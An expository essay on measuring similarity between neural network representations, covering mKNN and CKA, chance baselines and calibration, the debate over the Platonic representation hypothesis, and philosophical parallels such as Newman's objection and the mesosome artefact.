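Some criteria are so weak that every learner meets them. Suppose that two representations count as the same whenever some one-to-one mapping turns one into the other. A third learner, C, places the cat at 0, the bus at 1, the dog at 10 and the car at 11, so it groups the cat with the bus. The mapping that sends 0 to 0, 10 to 1, 11 to 10 and 1 to 11 turns C into A. Such a mapping exists for any two learners that give each item its own point, so agreement by this criterion would show only that both learners can tell the items apart.

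Mutual information is a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Kornblith and colleagues reject it as a way to compare representations, partly because any two stages of a fully reversible network share all the information in the input, so mutual information cannot distinguish them.

Allowing only linear mappings, which replace each coordinate with a weighted sum of the old ones, can still make different representations count as the same. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure unaffected by any reversible linear mapping can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many coordinates as there are test items, provided that no item's coordinates are a weighted sum of the others'. If A and C each used four such coordinates instead of one, a linear mapping could turn C into A exactly. This is a practical problem because networks often produce thousands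 of coordinates per input, and researchers may test them on only a thousand inputs.

Kornblith and colleagues also compared measures on ten copies of a small image network, trained from different random starting values. For each layer in one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another copy. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time. Two versions of canonical correlation analysis, which is unaffected by any reversible linear mapping, did so 1.4 and 10.6 per cent of the time. On transformers, however, all the measures did reasonably well.

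A much older version of this problem appears in the philosophy of science. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that we would then know almost nothing about it. By Newman's definition, two systems have the same structure if we can pair up their members so that a relation holds between members of one exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners. For example, a group of people has the same structure as a diagram with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other.

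Newman's objection is that any collection of things has any structure you like, as long as it contains the right number of things. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, explains that if a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, we can define one by pairing the things however the structure requires. So if we know only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we know little more than how many things there are. A claim about structure is informative only if it concerns what Newman calls "a given, definite, relation".

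The same holds for learners. We can always define *some* measure of closeness that puts the cat next to the dog in C. We would learn something if the two were close by ordinary distance, with the same rule for every learner and each item paired with itself, but in C they are far apart. Measures such as mKNN and CKA meet Newman's demand because they fix the relation and the pairing in advance.

His objection also applies to the inference from learners to the world. The claim that the world has the same structure as these representations is nearly empty unless the researcher names the relation in the world that is supposed to match closeness in the representation, such as common descent or a tendency to occur together. This is another reason for a target hypothesis that requires an *identifiable* structure.

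Philosophers have proposed similar restrictions on Russell's behalf. *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* (Bueno and Meier, 2019) proposes counting only real, physical relations that people can experience. According to *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited*, Newman had already considered counting only "important" relations, as opposed to "trivial" ones, and thought this hard to defend. Smithson points out that people who believe we have only structural knowledge aren't entitled to rely on an interpretation of the world that they say nobody can justify. Someone who compares learners doesn't have to hold that belief, so they can use what they know about which photograph shows which dog, and anything biologists know about dogs, to say what the relation is.

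*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* disputes that Newman's target was trivial, and distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, our knowledge is only a claim about the number of objects. On the second, it singles out a particular structure of relations without identifying the objects, which is far from trivial. The second reading would still be too weak for comparing learners, because C has exactly the same structure as A if we may ignore which point is the bus.

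### Measures that let nothing agree

At the other extreme, a researcher could count two representations as the same only if their coordinates match. Retraining A from new starting values might place the cat at 11, the dog at 10, the car at 1 and the bus at 0. Every coordinate would change, although the distances between them would stay the same. In larger networks, the order of the coordinates is also arbitrary.

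Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure should also ignore rotations, because common ways of choosing the starting values favour no direction, so training is equally likely to produce any rotated version of a representation. However, Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations in which one axis runs from "bright" to "dark", and a rotation would destroy that axis's meaning.

Even a measure that ignores rotations can be too strict. Shi and colleagues studied the linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with one linear mapping and reconstructs it with another. If the first mapping stretches the representation in some direction and the second undoes this, the output is unchanged. More training data therefore doesn't determine how stretched the representation is, and in ordinary training that depends on the random starting values.

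In the experiments, when training did not penalise large parameters, none of the 48 pairs of runs at each sample size agreed on neighbours, scaled distances or CKA within the tolerances set in advance. With the penalty, runs agreed reliably on all three from 4,096 examples upwards. At those sizes, runs with or without the penalty agreed reliably on a weaker criterion that ignores stretching of the representation, so the disagreement without the penalty is a poor reason to conclude that the runs had learned different things.

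A measure should not ignore a change just because a later step could undo it. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that batch normalisation, a common processing step, applies a reversible linear mapping yet changes how a network behaves. Kornblith and colleagues add that stretching a representation affects what the network learns next. How strict a measure should be depends on the claim it is used to support.

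The choice also depends on what the researcher has varied. Shi and colleagues analysed an idealised world much like the one behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, with two learners that had different contrastive objectives. In theory, the learners should learn the same relation but represent it on different scales, with one compressing large distances more than the other. With about 17 billion examples, 94 of 96 pairs of learners put all the distances among eight test items in the same order. Even with far more data, every pair still failed a test of the distances themselves. If a researcher changes the objective to test a rival explanation, a criterion based on exact distances could therefore show disagreement unrelated to the category.

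### Which measure bears on a natural category

Four kinds of agreement could bear on the claim that dogs fall into two groups: agreement on neighbours, on the boundary between the groups, on the information someone could read out of the representations, and on behaviour.

One reason to compare neighbours is that they may stay the same when other features change. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) suggests that the overall geometry of a representation may vary between people, or between runs of one network, and treats the pattern of neighbours as a further step of abstraction. But two learners can have a high mKNN score without any agreement on the two groups. If a greyhound's ten nearest neighbours are the same ten greyhounds in both learners, they score perfectly on that dog, however each learner arranges the breeds. The score also doesn't reflect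 how far an item could move before its neighbours changed. The dog would have to move four units towards the car in A before the car became its nearest neighbour, but only half a unit in B.

Comparing the boundaries is more direct. The researcher can apply the same clustering rule to each learner separately and check whether it groups the same dogs together. In the four-item example, suppose the rule adds the shortest links first. In A, two links of length 1 form the pairs, and a link of length 9 joins them. In B, the corresponding lengths are 5, 5 and 6. The groups are the same, but the ratio of the last link to the one before it is 9 in A and 1.2 in B. The researcher should report the ratios as well as the matching groups, because a category that barely stands out in one learner is poor evidence of a real gap.

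Agreement on groups is the weakest criterion in the table above, but that is acceptable because the claim is only about groups. However, the result can depend on k, the number of nearest neighbours each item is linked to. With k = 1, the items form the two pairs in both learners, but with k = 2, the dog links to the car and all four items form one group.

Being able to read information out of a representation is usually a weaker sign of a category. The standard test is to train a simple classifier on the representation and check whether it can tell the two groups apart. If the representation has as many coordinates as there are dogs, a linear classifier can usually learn any division of them, even an arbitrary one such as whether each was born on a Tuesday. The test is therefore informative only if the researcher applies the classifier to dogs it wasn't trained on. Even then, success shows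 only that the learner has kept the information, and it may also have kept details unrelated to the category, such as the time of day and the brand of camera.

Similar representations tend to make similar information available. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that the Procrustes distance between suitably scaled representations limits how much the results of such readouts can differ on average. This is a good reason to use Procrustes distance for a claim about everything the learners know about dogs. For a claim about one division, an average over all possible readouts may hide a large difference in the readout that matters. Sharing neighbours does not guarantee even a limit on the average difference, as the failure of the redshift formulas for galaxies showed.

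Behaviour is easier to compare because outputs have a fixed meaning. If two networks name a photograph, anyone can see whether they gave the same name. Klabunde and colleagues point out that networks that behave differently must have different representations somewhere, unless the whole difference arises in the final step, but networks that behave alike may also have quite different representations. Networks may also agree only on easy inputs.

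For a natural category, the most relevant behaviour is generalisation. Suppose the researcher teaches each learner a new fact about a few dogs in one group, such as that they are prone to a certain disease. If the learners extend the fact to the rest of that group but not to the other group, they are using the division, not just storing it. This test also partly meets Landau and Keren's demand to study what a network does with its internal states.

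For the division of dogs, agreement on the boundary should come first, supported by a test of generalisation. A high mKNN or CKA is useful background, but the learners could agree about nearly everything else and the two groups could still be an artefact of the cameras. For a claim about the whole arrangement of a representation, such as the Platonic representation hypothesis, the stronger criteria matter most.

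### Fixing the measure before seeing the scores

A researcher who computes all the scores before choosing which to report can support almost any conclusion about A and B. An enthusiast would report an mKNN of 1, and a sceptic would report that the gap between the groups has almost closed. The researcher can prevent this by writing down beforehand which items to compare, how to prepare the representations, which measure and settings to use, what score counts as agreement, and what each rival explanation predicts. The measure must also be able to test the rival explanation. If the cameras might have created the division, mKNN is a bad choice, because it could remain high whether or not the division survived a change of camera.

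The researcher should list the criteria that the pair meets and those that it fails, instead of giving a single score. A and B agree on groups, neighbours, spanning tree and the order of all distances, but they disagree on relative distances, since the ratio of the gaps is 9 in one and 1.2 in the other. With this list, readers can see that they can use the result for groups but not for relative distances.

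Shi and colleagues recorded many of their predictions, settings and decision rules in advance, and some of the predictions failed. They expected networks trained on small images with two contrastive objectives to agree on neighbours, as in the idealised world, but with 500,000 training images, all 64 pairs disagreed. Because they had already recorded the criterion, they could not replace it with a weaker one that the networks would have met, and they reported the failure.

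## Checking a similarity score against chance, sample size and layer choice

Suppose two learners score a perfect 1 on mKNN for the cat, the dog, the car and the bus, with k = 1. If we shuffle one learner's four points among the items, one shuffle in three produces the same two pairs, and the score is again 1. A perfect score on four items is therefore weak evidence. Larger comparisons have the same problem in less obvious forms. The dispute over image and text networks shows most of these forms, because five groups of researchers have studied overlapping sets of networks and reached different conclusions.

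### The experiment behind the hypothesis

The best-known evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis comes from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Huh and colleagues gave the pictures to image networks of various sizes and the captions to language models from three families. The language models had trained only on text, and CLIP was the only family of image networks that had trained on pictures with captions.

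A network processes its input in a series of layers, each with its own representation, and nobody knows in advance which layer of an image network corresponds to which layer of a language model. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest mKNN score. They calculated each score from every item's ten nearest pictures in the image network and ten nearest captions in the language model. Before measuring distances, they capped the largest 5 per cent of the numbers in each representation, because transformers tend to produce a few extreme values.

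The overlap rose roughly linearly with language ability, which Huh and colleagues measured by how well a model predicted a sample of web text. More capable image networks also agreed better with the language models. More detailed captions raised the overlap, as expected if shared information limits agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether the top score of 0.16 meant strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

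They had first tried CKA, which showed a "very weak trend" even among networks of the same type. They preferred nearest neighbours because it may not matter exactly how similar a network makes two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That reason is fair, and they also published results for other measures, but they chose nearest neighbours after seeing some of the scores. The experiment is therefore better evidence about near neighbours than about similarity in general.

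### What random pairings score

Suppose somebody pairs the pictures with the captions at random. Each picture has ten nearest neighbours among the other 1,023 items, and each of those has a probability of 10/1,023 of also being on the list for the random caption. For n items, the null baseline is therefore:

expected mKNN = k / (n − 1) = 10 / 1,023 ≈ 0.0098

A score of 0.16 is about 16 times this baseline. The baseline depends only on k and n, which the researcher chooses, so it is the same for every pair of networks.

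The null baseline of CKA depends on the networks themselves. Shi and colleagues give it as:

expected CKA = √(p_A × p_B) / (n − 1)

Here p is the effective dimension of a representation, which is the square of its total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along its separate directions. If the items vary equally in 50 directions and in no others, p is 50. If nearly all the variation lies in one direction, p is close to 1. With 1,024 items, two networks with p = 50 score about 0.05 by chance, and two with p = 500 score about 0.49.

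CKA can give a high score to two networks that arrange the items in unrelated ways, because the tables it compares include every item's inner product with itself. When the items spread out in many directions, these products are large and nearly all the others are small, so the two tables look alike, with large numbers down the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere.

A wide network, which produces many numbers for each input, has room for more directions. Gröger and colleagues show that the baseline for random representations grows roughly as the width divided by the number of items. In the comparison of image and text networks, this ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8. They also prove that width can inflate genuine agreement. If two networks share even a small part of their signal and the number of items stays fixed, CKA approaches 1 as the networks get wider.

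The rise may also have a less artificial cause. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) treat a representation as a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input, such as being furry or having wheels. In a narrow network these directions interfere with one another, differently in each network. A wider network can place them closer to right angles, so the attributes that two networks share have more influence on the score. Across 30 networks, the attribute directions were closer to right angles in the wider ones, while the raw representations were not. If this account is right, wider networks agree more partly because they represent attributes with less interference. But the formula for the baseline holds for any representations, so a researcher who compares networks of different widths still has to allow for the baseline.

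### The best of many layers

Taking the highest of many scores also inflates the result. If chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of ten would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a thousand about 3.2. Comparing every layer of one 32-layer network with every layer of another gives 1,024 scores. Neighbouring layers have similar representations, so their scores are not independent and the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with depth. When Gröger and colleagues filled the layers of artificial networks with random numbers, the highest CKA was greater for networks with 128 layers than for those with two.

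Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so a raw CKA score could rise with model size even if the larger models' representations of the pictures and captions were no more alike.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. The procedure for one image network and one language model is as follows.

1. Calculate the score in the usual way, including the search for the best pair of layers. Call it s.
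2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, using the same shuffle in every layer of the language model. Repeat the whole calculation, including the search.
3. Do this many times, for example 200, with a new shuffle each time.
4. Sort the shuffled scores together with s, and find the value t that marks the top 5 per cent. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 scores in ascending order.
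5. The calibrated score is (s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t.

If s is 0.50 and t is 0.45, for example, the calibrated score is 0.09. If s is 0.16 and t is 0.02, it is 0.14. A perfect score stays at 1. The search for the highest-scoring pair of layers has to be repeated within each shuffle. When Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair separately and then took the highest result, the scores were inflated again.

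The procedure assumes that the items are interchangeable. Suppose the researcher who studies dogs has ten photographs of each dog. Shuffling individual photographs would treat them as independent items, which makes chance agreement look rarer than it is. The researcher should instead shuffle the dogs, keeping each dog's photographs together.

Shuffling also tests only whether chance explains the agreement. If two networks both group photos of dogs by the brand of camera used, shuffling destroys that agreement just as it would destroy agreement about a real division among the dogs, so the calibrated score stays high. A researcher still needs discriminating variations to rule out the cameras as the source of the agreement.

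Gröger and colleagues applied the procedure to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 image networks, using the same Wikipedia items as the original experiment. The table gives the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's ability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, turned into a similarity score | 0.89 | 0.39 |
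| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They also tried a version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances, and it showed no alignment after calibration. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are or on the arrangement as a whole. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Results for video networks were similar, with no trend in CKA but a rise in mKNN with language ability for the two largest video networks.

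A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86, but it is not zero. Gröger and colleagues describe the result as little evidence for global convergence, not as evidence against it.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1 per cent. In a collection this small, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the few other cars, and two networks can agree on them because nothing else is closer. In a collection of millions, the nearest picture might show a different car from the same angle, while the nearest caption might name the same model photographed from another side, so the two networks could have different nearest neighbours even though both are sensible.

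In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement holds in larger collections. After removing near-duplicates, they looked for the neighbours of the same 1,024 Wikipedia items among up to 15 million items.

| Items searched | mKNN with k = 1 | mKNN with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

When k grew with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1 per cent, the overlap stayed about the same. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so a large collection does not lower the score for every pair.

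The score of 0.008 for 15 million items is about 12,000 times its null baseline, whereas the score of 0.135 for 1,024 items is only about 14 times its own. A defender of the hypothesis could cite this difference in its favor. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so exceeding chance by a large factor is not evidence of convergence. Their reply is right if the claim is that networks are arriving at the same representation, but the comparison with chance is the relevant one for the weaker claim that they have picked up some of the same structure.

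The relation with language ability also depended on scale. It was clear with 1,024 items. With a million items, it disappeared at k = 10 and returned at k = 10,000, which is the nearest 1 per cent. The original trend therefore concerns broad groups of items. The "local" agreement that survived calibration does too, because Gröger and colleagues also used the nearest 1 per cent.

Shi and colleagues found a similar fall in another collection of captioned photographs. When they enlarged it from 256 to 16,384 items, the median mKNN between image and text networks at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. But the scores for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by at most 4 per cent when k was the same fraction of the collection. That fraction sets how finely mKNN compares two networks, so enlarging the collection without changing k makes the test stricter. They conclude that the fall is at least partly an effect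 of scale.

This is consistent with Koepke and colleagues, who also interpret the fall as a loss of agreement about detail. It mainly means that mKNN scores from two studies are comparable only if k is the same share of the items in both. A stricter test doesn't necessarily lower the score. In the same experiment, the overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starting values hardly changed as the collection grew. The fall for image and text networks therefore reflects real disagreement about which items are closest to each other.

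### Newer models, extra captions and a ceiling

Huh and colleagues predicted that better language models would agree more closely with image networks. Koepke and colleagues checked this with 55 language models, many of them newer than the ones Huh and colleagues used. They fitted a line to the results for the original models and tested how well it predicted the agreement of newer models that beat the strongest original model on at least one test.

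The answer depended on the measure of ability. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average, and agreement appeared to have levelled off. The same was true of newer models that had been trained only to predict text. But on a test of common sense and a test of predicting Wikipedia text, the line still explained 30 and 49 per cent of the variation, respectively.

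Koepke and colleagues give more weight to the reasoning tests, partly because recent models all score close to the maximum on the older ones. But the theoretical argument for convergence is about learning which things occur together, and text prediction measures that more directly than arithmetic does. The image networks were all versions of DINOv2, so a limit on the image side could have caused the levelling off, although it appeared with all four sizes. Measuring similarity this way requires access to a model's internal representations, which rules out most leading commercial models.

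The original experiment also gave each picture exactly one caption, although many captions can suit one picture and many pictures can suit one caption. Koepke and colleagues used a collection with 11 generated captions for each photograph and another with 12 generated images for each text. Overlap fell as they added alternatives, even when they counted any item from the same source as a match. A picture's nearest neighbours were now other pictures of the same text, while the text's nearest neighbours were still different texts. They treat this as a fault in the measure. The score remained stable when they let k vary so that each neighbourhood covered a constant radius.

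They also compared the agreement between image and text networks with the agreement between pairs of image networks, to judge how much one could reasonably expect. The items were ImageNet photographs with generated captions of up to 500 words.

| What they compared | Image–text agreement as a share of the agreement between image networks |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 83–92% |
| Rank order of all distances | 51–58% |
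| Rank order of distances within one class of object | 77–85% |

Longer captions helped, but going beyond 100 to 250 words added little, so missing description does not fully explain the gap. Agreement on the order of distances was highest, at 0.75, when Koepke and colleagues kept only the three directions in which the items varied most. It fell to 0.55 when they included the rest. They conclude that images and text share a coarse layout but organise the details differently.

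The figures only partly fit this conclusion. Relative to the ceiling, the networks did better on the finer detail of order within a class than on the order of all distances. The ceiling also doesn't measure truth, because two image networks receive the same pixels and can agree about a background or lighting effect that no caption mentions. Part of the gap between images and text may come from such shared confounds, which a second sensor removes. That would be a reason to compare different sensors.

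### Neighbours, trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Unlike mKNN, CKA covers the whole collection and depends on exact distances. The difference in results could therefore come from the change in range or in what the measure compares.

To separate the two, You and colleagues measured the share of links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common. This measure covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances. With 500 shuffles per pair, the overlap was above chance for all of the same 204 pairs of networks. It generally rose with model size, as mKNN did, and its rank correlation with mKNN was 0.968.

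They then required the distances to match as well. Each shared link received a weight:

weight = exp(−|log(a / b)| / τ)

Here a and b are the link's lengths in the two networks, each divided by a typical long distance in its own network, and τ sets the tolerance. If one length is 10 per cent greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01.

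| Tolerance τ | Share of the mKNN score that remained | Share of the tree score that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores have to fall as the tolerance shrinks, which You and colleagues acknowledge. The rise with model size also flattened for both measures, which is more informative. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text networks. They conclude that networks converge on relations, near and far, but much less on distances.

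The scores at τ = 1 are roughly what we would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 15 to 20 per cent. Distances in spaces with thousands of dimensions often vary little, so 15 per cent could be most of the difference between a near item and a distant one.

Shi and colleagues doubt that the trees add much to the evidence. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, because swapping that link in for a longer one would shorten any tree that lacked it. In the networks they studied, these links made up about 85 per cent of each tree and 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared. The tree score therefore largely measures the same thing as mKNN with k = 1, which also explains the correlation of 0.968. Only the remaining links, which join separate clusters of neighbours, test agreement across the whole collection. Their overlap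 was above chance in at least 93 per cent of pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that it rises with model size.

The disagreement about distances is harder to dismiss. If image and text networks differed only in how much they compress long distances, like the two contrastive learners in the idealised world, some rising curve would convert one network's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues fitted such curves to 136 pairs of networks. Compared with a straight line, the best curve typically removed only about a tenth of 1 per cent of the mismatch, or less. Image and text networks therefore differ in which items they place further apart, as well as in how they scale the distances.

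### When calibration removes a trend

The finding that CKA loses its trend may be partly an artefact. Gröger and colleagues take the highest CKA over all pairs of layers and subtract a threshold based on the highest score in each shuffle. Shi and colleagues show that this threshold tracks the largest null baseline among all pairs of layers. That baseline comes from the pair with the largest effective dimension, which may not be the pair that agrees best.

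Suppose an image network agrees best with the middle layers of two language models, and the larger model also has a late layer with a very high effective dimension.

| | Smaller language model | Larger language model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest CKA, in the middle layers | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Null baseline in those layers | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Largest null baseline in any layers | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Score corrected by the baseline in the same layers | 0.33 | 0.44 |
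| Score corrected by the largest baseline | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Agreement in the middle layers has increased, but the calibrated score has gone down because of a layer that did not contribute to that agreement. The procedure is still a valid test of what it was designed to test, whether two networks agree at all once we allow for the search. It is less suitable for deciding which of two pairs agrees more.

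This seems to have happened with real networks. Shi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, averaged over the image networks.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed, weakened or reversed the trend in the three families where the largest baseline grew at least as fast as CKA. In Pythia, CKA grew almost four times as fast as the threshold, and the trend remained. Shi and colleagues had predicted that Pythia would lose its trend and reported that they were wrong, though the result fits their explanation of when trends disappear. The trends in mKNN changed by no more than 0.06 in any family, as expected for a measure with the same baseline for all layers.

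With the layers fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, calibrated CKA still rose with model size in all four families. Whether networks become more alike in their overall arrangement is therefore an open question. But the evidence for a rise is not strong, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons include only three sizes each, and three models would fall into size order by chance one time in six. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the highest score did not prevent the LLaMA-1 trend from reversing.

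Capping extreme values, as Huh and colleagues had done, is a seemingly minor choice, but it had an even larger effect. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, after subtraction of the average chance score, the correlation with model size was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN with the cap, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it. This is one family at one depth, but it shows that even the trend in mKNN, which survived every calibration, can depend on how the researcher prepares the numbers. The cap may well be the better choice, since a few extreme values can dominate every distance. If so, researchers should defend it on those grounds and report both results.

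### What this establishes about different sensors

Everyone in the dispute accepts that image and text networks agree far more than chance would produce. The agreement covers broad groups, appears in all 204 pairs of networks after calibration, and extends to video and text. Koepke and colleagues also found it between sound recordings and text, although better language models did not agree more with the sound network. These results support the claim that learners with different sensors form categories as broad as animals or vehicles.

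The critics have shown that agreement weakens as the comparison becomes finer, though much less between networks with the same sensor. This counts against the claim that networks are already close to a single shared representation. It doesn't show that finer categories are unreal, because a caption may leave out the details that distinguish them. Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models agree better with text-embedding models on common words than on rare ones, which suggests that some disagreement comes from too few training examples.

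All these comparisons also have text on one side, so the agreement could come from the categories of the people who wrote the text. Comparing photographs with depth scans, or sound with video, would give better evidence about natural categories. The tests on galaxies come closer to this, since both sets of data came from telescopes.

### A checklist

Before relying on a similarity score, a researcher should be able to answer yes to these questions.

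1. Does the report give the score for randomly paired items, calculated with the same search over layers?
2. Did the shuffling keep related items together, such as several photographs of one dog?
3. Does the result hold for layers fixed in advance, or chosen on one half of the items and tested on the other?
4. Does the result hold for several values of k and several sample sizes, and is k the same share of the items wherever the report compares scores?
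5. Is there a score for two learners with the same sensor, for comparison?
6. Does the trend survive a change in preparation, such as removing the cap on extreme values?
7. Do the test items include rare cases, close alternatives and more than one description of the same thing?

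## What disagreement among learners shows

Disagreement between two learners that persists after all these checks does not by itself show that the category is not natural. Biologists were right to reject the mesosome, a supposed part of the bacterial cell, but they needed more evidence than the conflict between their methods.

### The mesosome

Electron microscopes work in a vacuum, so biologists had to prepare bacteria before looking inside them. They usually fixed (chemically hardened) the cells with osmium tetroxide, embedded them in resin and cut them into very thin slices. The slices often showed a bag of membrane inside the cell. *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (Nanninga, 2023) describes how one biologist thought the bag was the bacterial counterpart of the mitochondrion, which supplies energy in the cells of animals and plants. In another theory, the bag anchored the cell's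 DNA and then split in two to separate the copies.

Around 1967 Nanninga began using a method that needed no fixative. He froze the bacteria, cracked them open in a vacuum and examined a metal cast of the broken surface. He saw no mesosomes, but they appeared when he fixed the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them. He concluded that the preparation might be creating them. At conferences he met disbelief and sometimes open hostility, but by the mid-1980s most specialists agreed with him.

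If Nanninga had frozen only unfixed cells, he might have seen no mesosomes because his method couldn't show them. It failed to show the nucleoid clearly, though this region, which contains the bacterium's DNA, certainly exists. But the method did show mesosomes in fixed cells, so their absence from the images of unfixed cells was evidence that unfixed cells don't have them. Two findings count against the possibility that freezing destroyed a delicate structure that the fixative preserved. Yeast cells could resume growing after being frozen and thawed, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology*, later experiments showed that the fixatives directly damage membranes.

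Philosophers disagree about whether biologists used robustness reasoning to settle whether mesosomes exist. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that such reasoning had failed, because for 15 years microscopists had treated pictures from a variety of preparations as evidence for mesosomes. Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, replied that biologists believed in mesosomes while the more robust body of evidence favoured them, and stopped believing when the evidence against them became more robust. This reply requires a way to compare degrees of robustness, and nobody has produced one. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, argues that biologists instead asked which experimental processes were reliable, and that robustness reasoning would never have led them to believe in mesosomes at all. Marcel Weber sees in the case only an ordinary experiment showing that the fixative causes mesosomes to appear.

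These accounts conflict less if robustness analysis means ruling out rival explanations, as Schupbach proposes, rather than counting the methods that agree. Most of the early preparations used the same fixative, so their agreement could not test whether the fixative was responsible. Freezing unfixed cells did test this, and it was also the causal experiment that Weber describes. Hudson is still right that biologists needed separate reasons to trust the freezing method.

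Even an artefact can carry information. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports that bacteria treated with a harmful compound often contained mesosome-like structures, which were inconspicuous in untreated bacteria. The fixative may create these structures, but their number seems to depend on the condition of the cell's membrane.

### Five other explanations

A learner can miss a real category for at least five reasons.

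| Explanation | Check | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor does not carry the information | Train a simple classifier to read the category from the learner's representation, and another to read it from the raw recordings. Then remove the extra information from the other learner's data | Neither classifier beats guessing, and the learners agree once they have the same information |
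| The learner is too weak | Train larger versions on the same recordings | The category appears as the learner grows |
| The objective does not reward the distinction | Read the category out with a simple classifier, then change the objective | The classifier succeeds although the learner does not group by the category, and a new objective produces the grouping |
| Training can end in several equally good solutions | Retrain the same network from new starting values | The reruns disagree with one another about as much as with the other learner |
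| The measure is too strict | Repeat the comparison with a weaker criterion | The learners agree on groups but not on neighbours or distances |

Agreement between reruns of the same learner sets a ceiling on the agreement we can expect between different learners. If two learners with different sensors score 0.5 and reruns of either one score 0.55, little of the disagreement can be due to the sensors. If the reruns score 0.95, much of it could be. Human researchers vary in a similar way. *Persistent Evidential Discordance* (Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros, 2024) cites a study in which independent teams analysed the same data and often reached conflicting findings.

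With five explanations available, someone who believes in a category can nearly always excuse a learner that fails to find it. The sociologist Harry Collins called this kind of problem the experimenter's regress, in which scientists trust a result because a good instrument produced it, but judge the instrument by whether it produces the right result. Culp argued in 1995 that scientists can escape the regress when independent methods agree, as when DNA sequencing techniques rely on different chemistry and different theoretical assumptions. That doesn't help when the methods disagree. The researcher can instead use positive controls, such as established breeds, and decide in advance which checks to run and what would count as a failure. They should also apply the same checks to learners that agree, since otherwise they will only re-examine unwelcome results.

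### A camera and a sonar

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* predicts that agents that rely on vision and agents that rely on sonar will learn different abstractions. A commenter replies that the two groups should still share many abstractions, though each would also have some of its own. Both claims can be true, because agents can differ in some abstractions and share many others.

Suppose a researcher has 400 objects of the same size, all made of the same plastic: 100 red balls, 100 blue balls, 100 red cubes and 100 blue cubes. One learner trains on photographs of the objects, and another trains on the echoes of a sound pulse. The camera learner forms four clusters, one for each combination of shape and colour. The sonar learner forms two, one for balls and one for cubes.

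Their mKNN score would be very low. With k = 10, the camera learner picks each object's neighbours from the 99 others of the same shape and colour, and the sonar learner picks them from the 199 others of the same shape. If the order within the groups is otherwise unrelated, the expected overlap is 10/199, or about 0.05. This is only about twice the 10/399, or 0.025, expected from random pairing, although the learners agree perfectly about shape. A weaker criterion can detect this agreement, because each of the camera learner's clusters lies entirely inside one of the sonar learner's. Image and text networks may likewise still agree about broader groups even though their overlap falls in larger collections.

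To investigate the disagreement about colour, the researcher trains simple classifiers on the sonar learner's representations of 200 objects and tests them on the other 200. Suppose they identify shape 99 per cent of the time and colour 51 per cent of the time. Guessing would score between 43 and 57 per cent in about 95 per cent of such tests, so there is no sign of colour in the representations. Classifiers trained on the raw echoes or on a larger sonar learner's representations do no better on colour.

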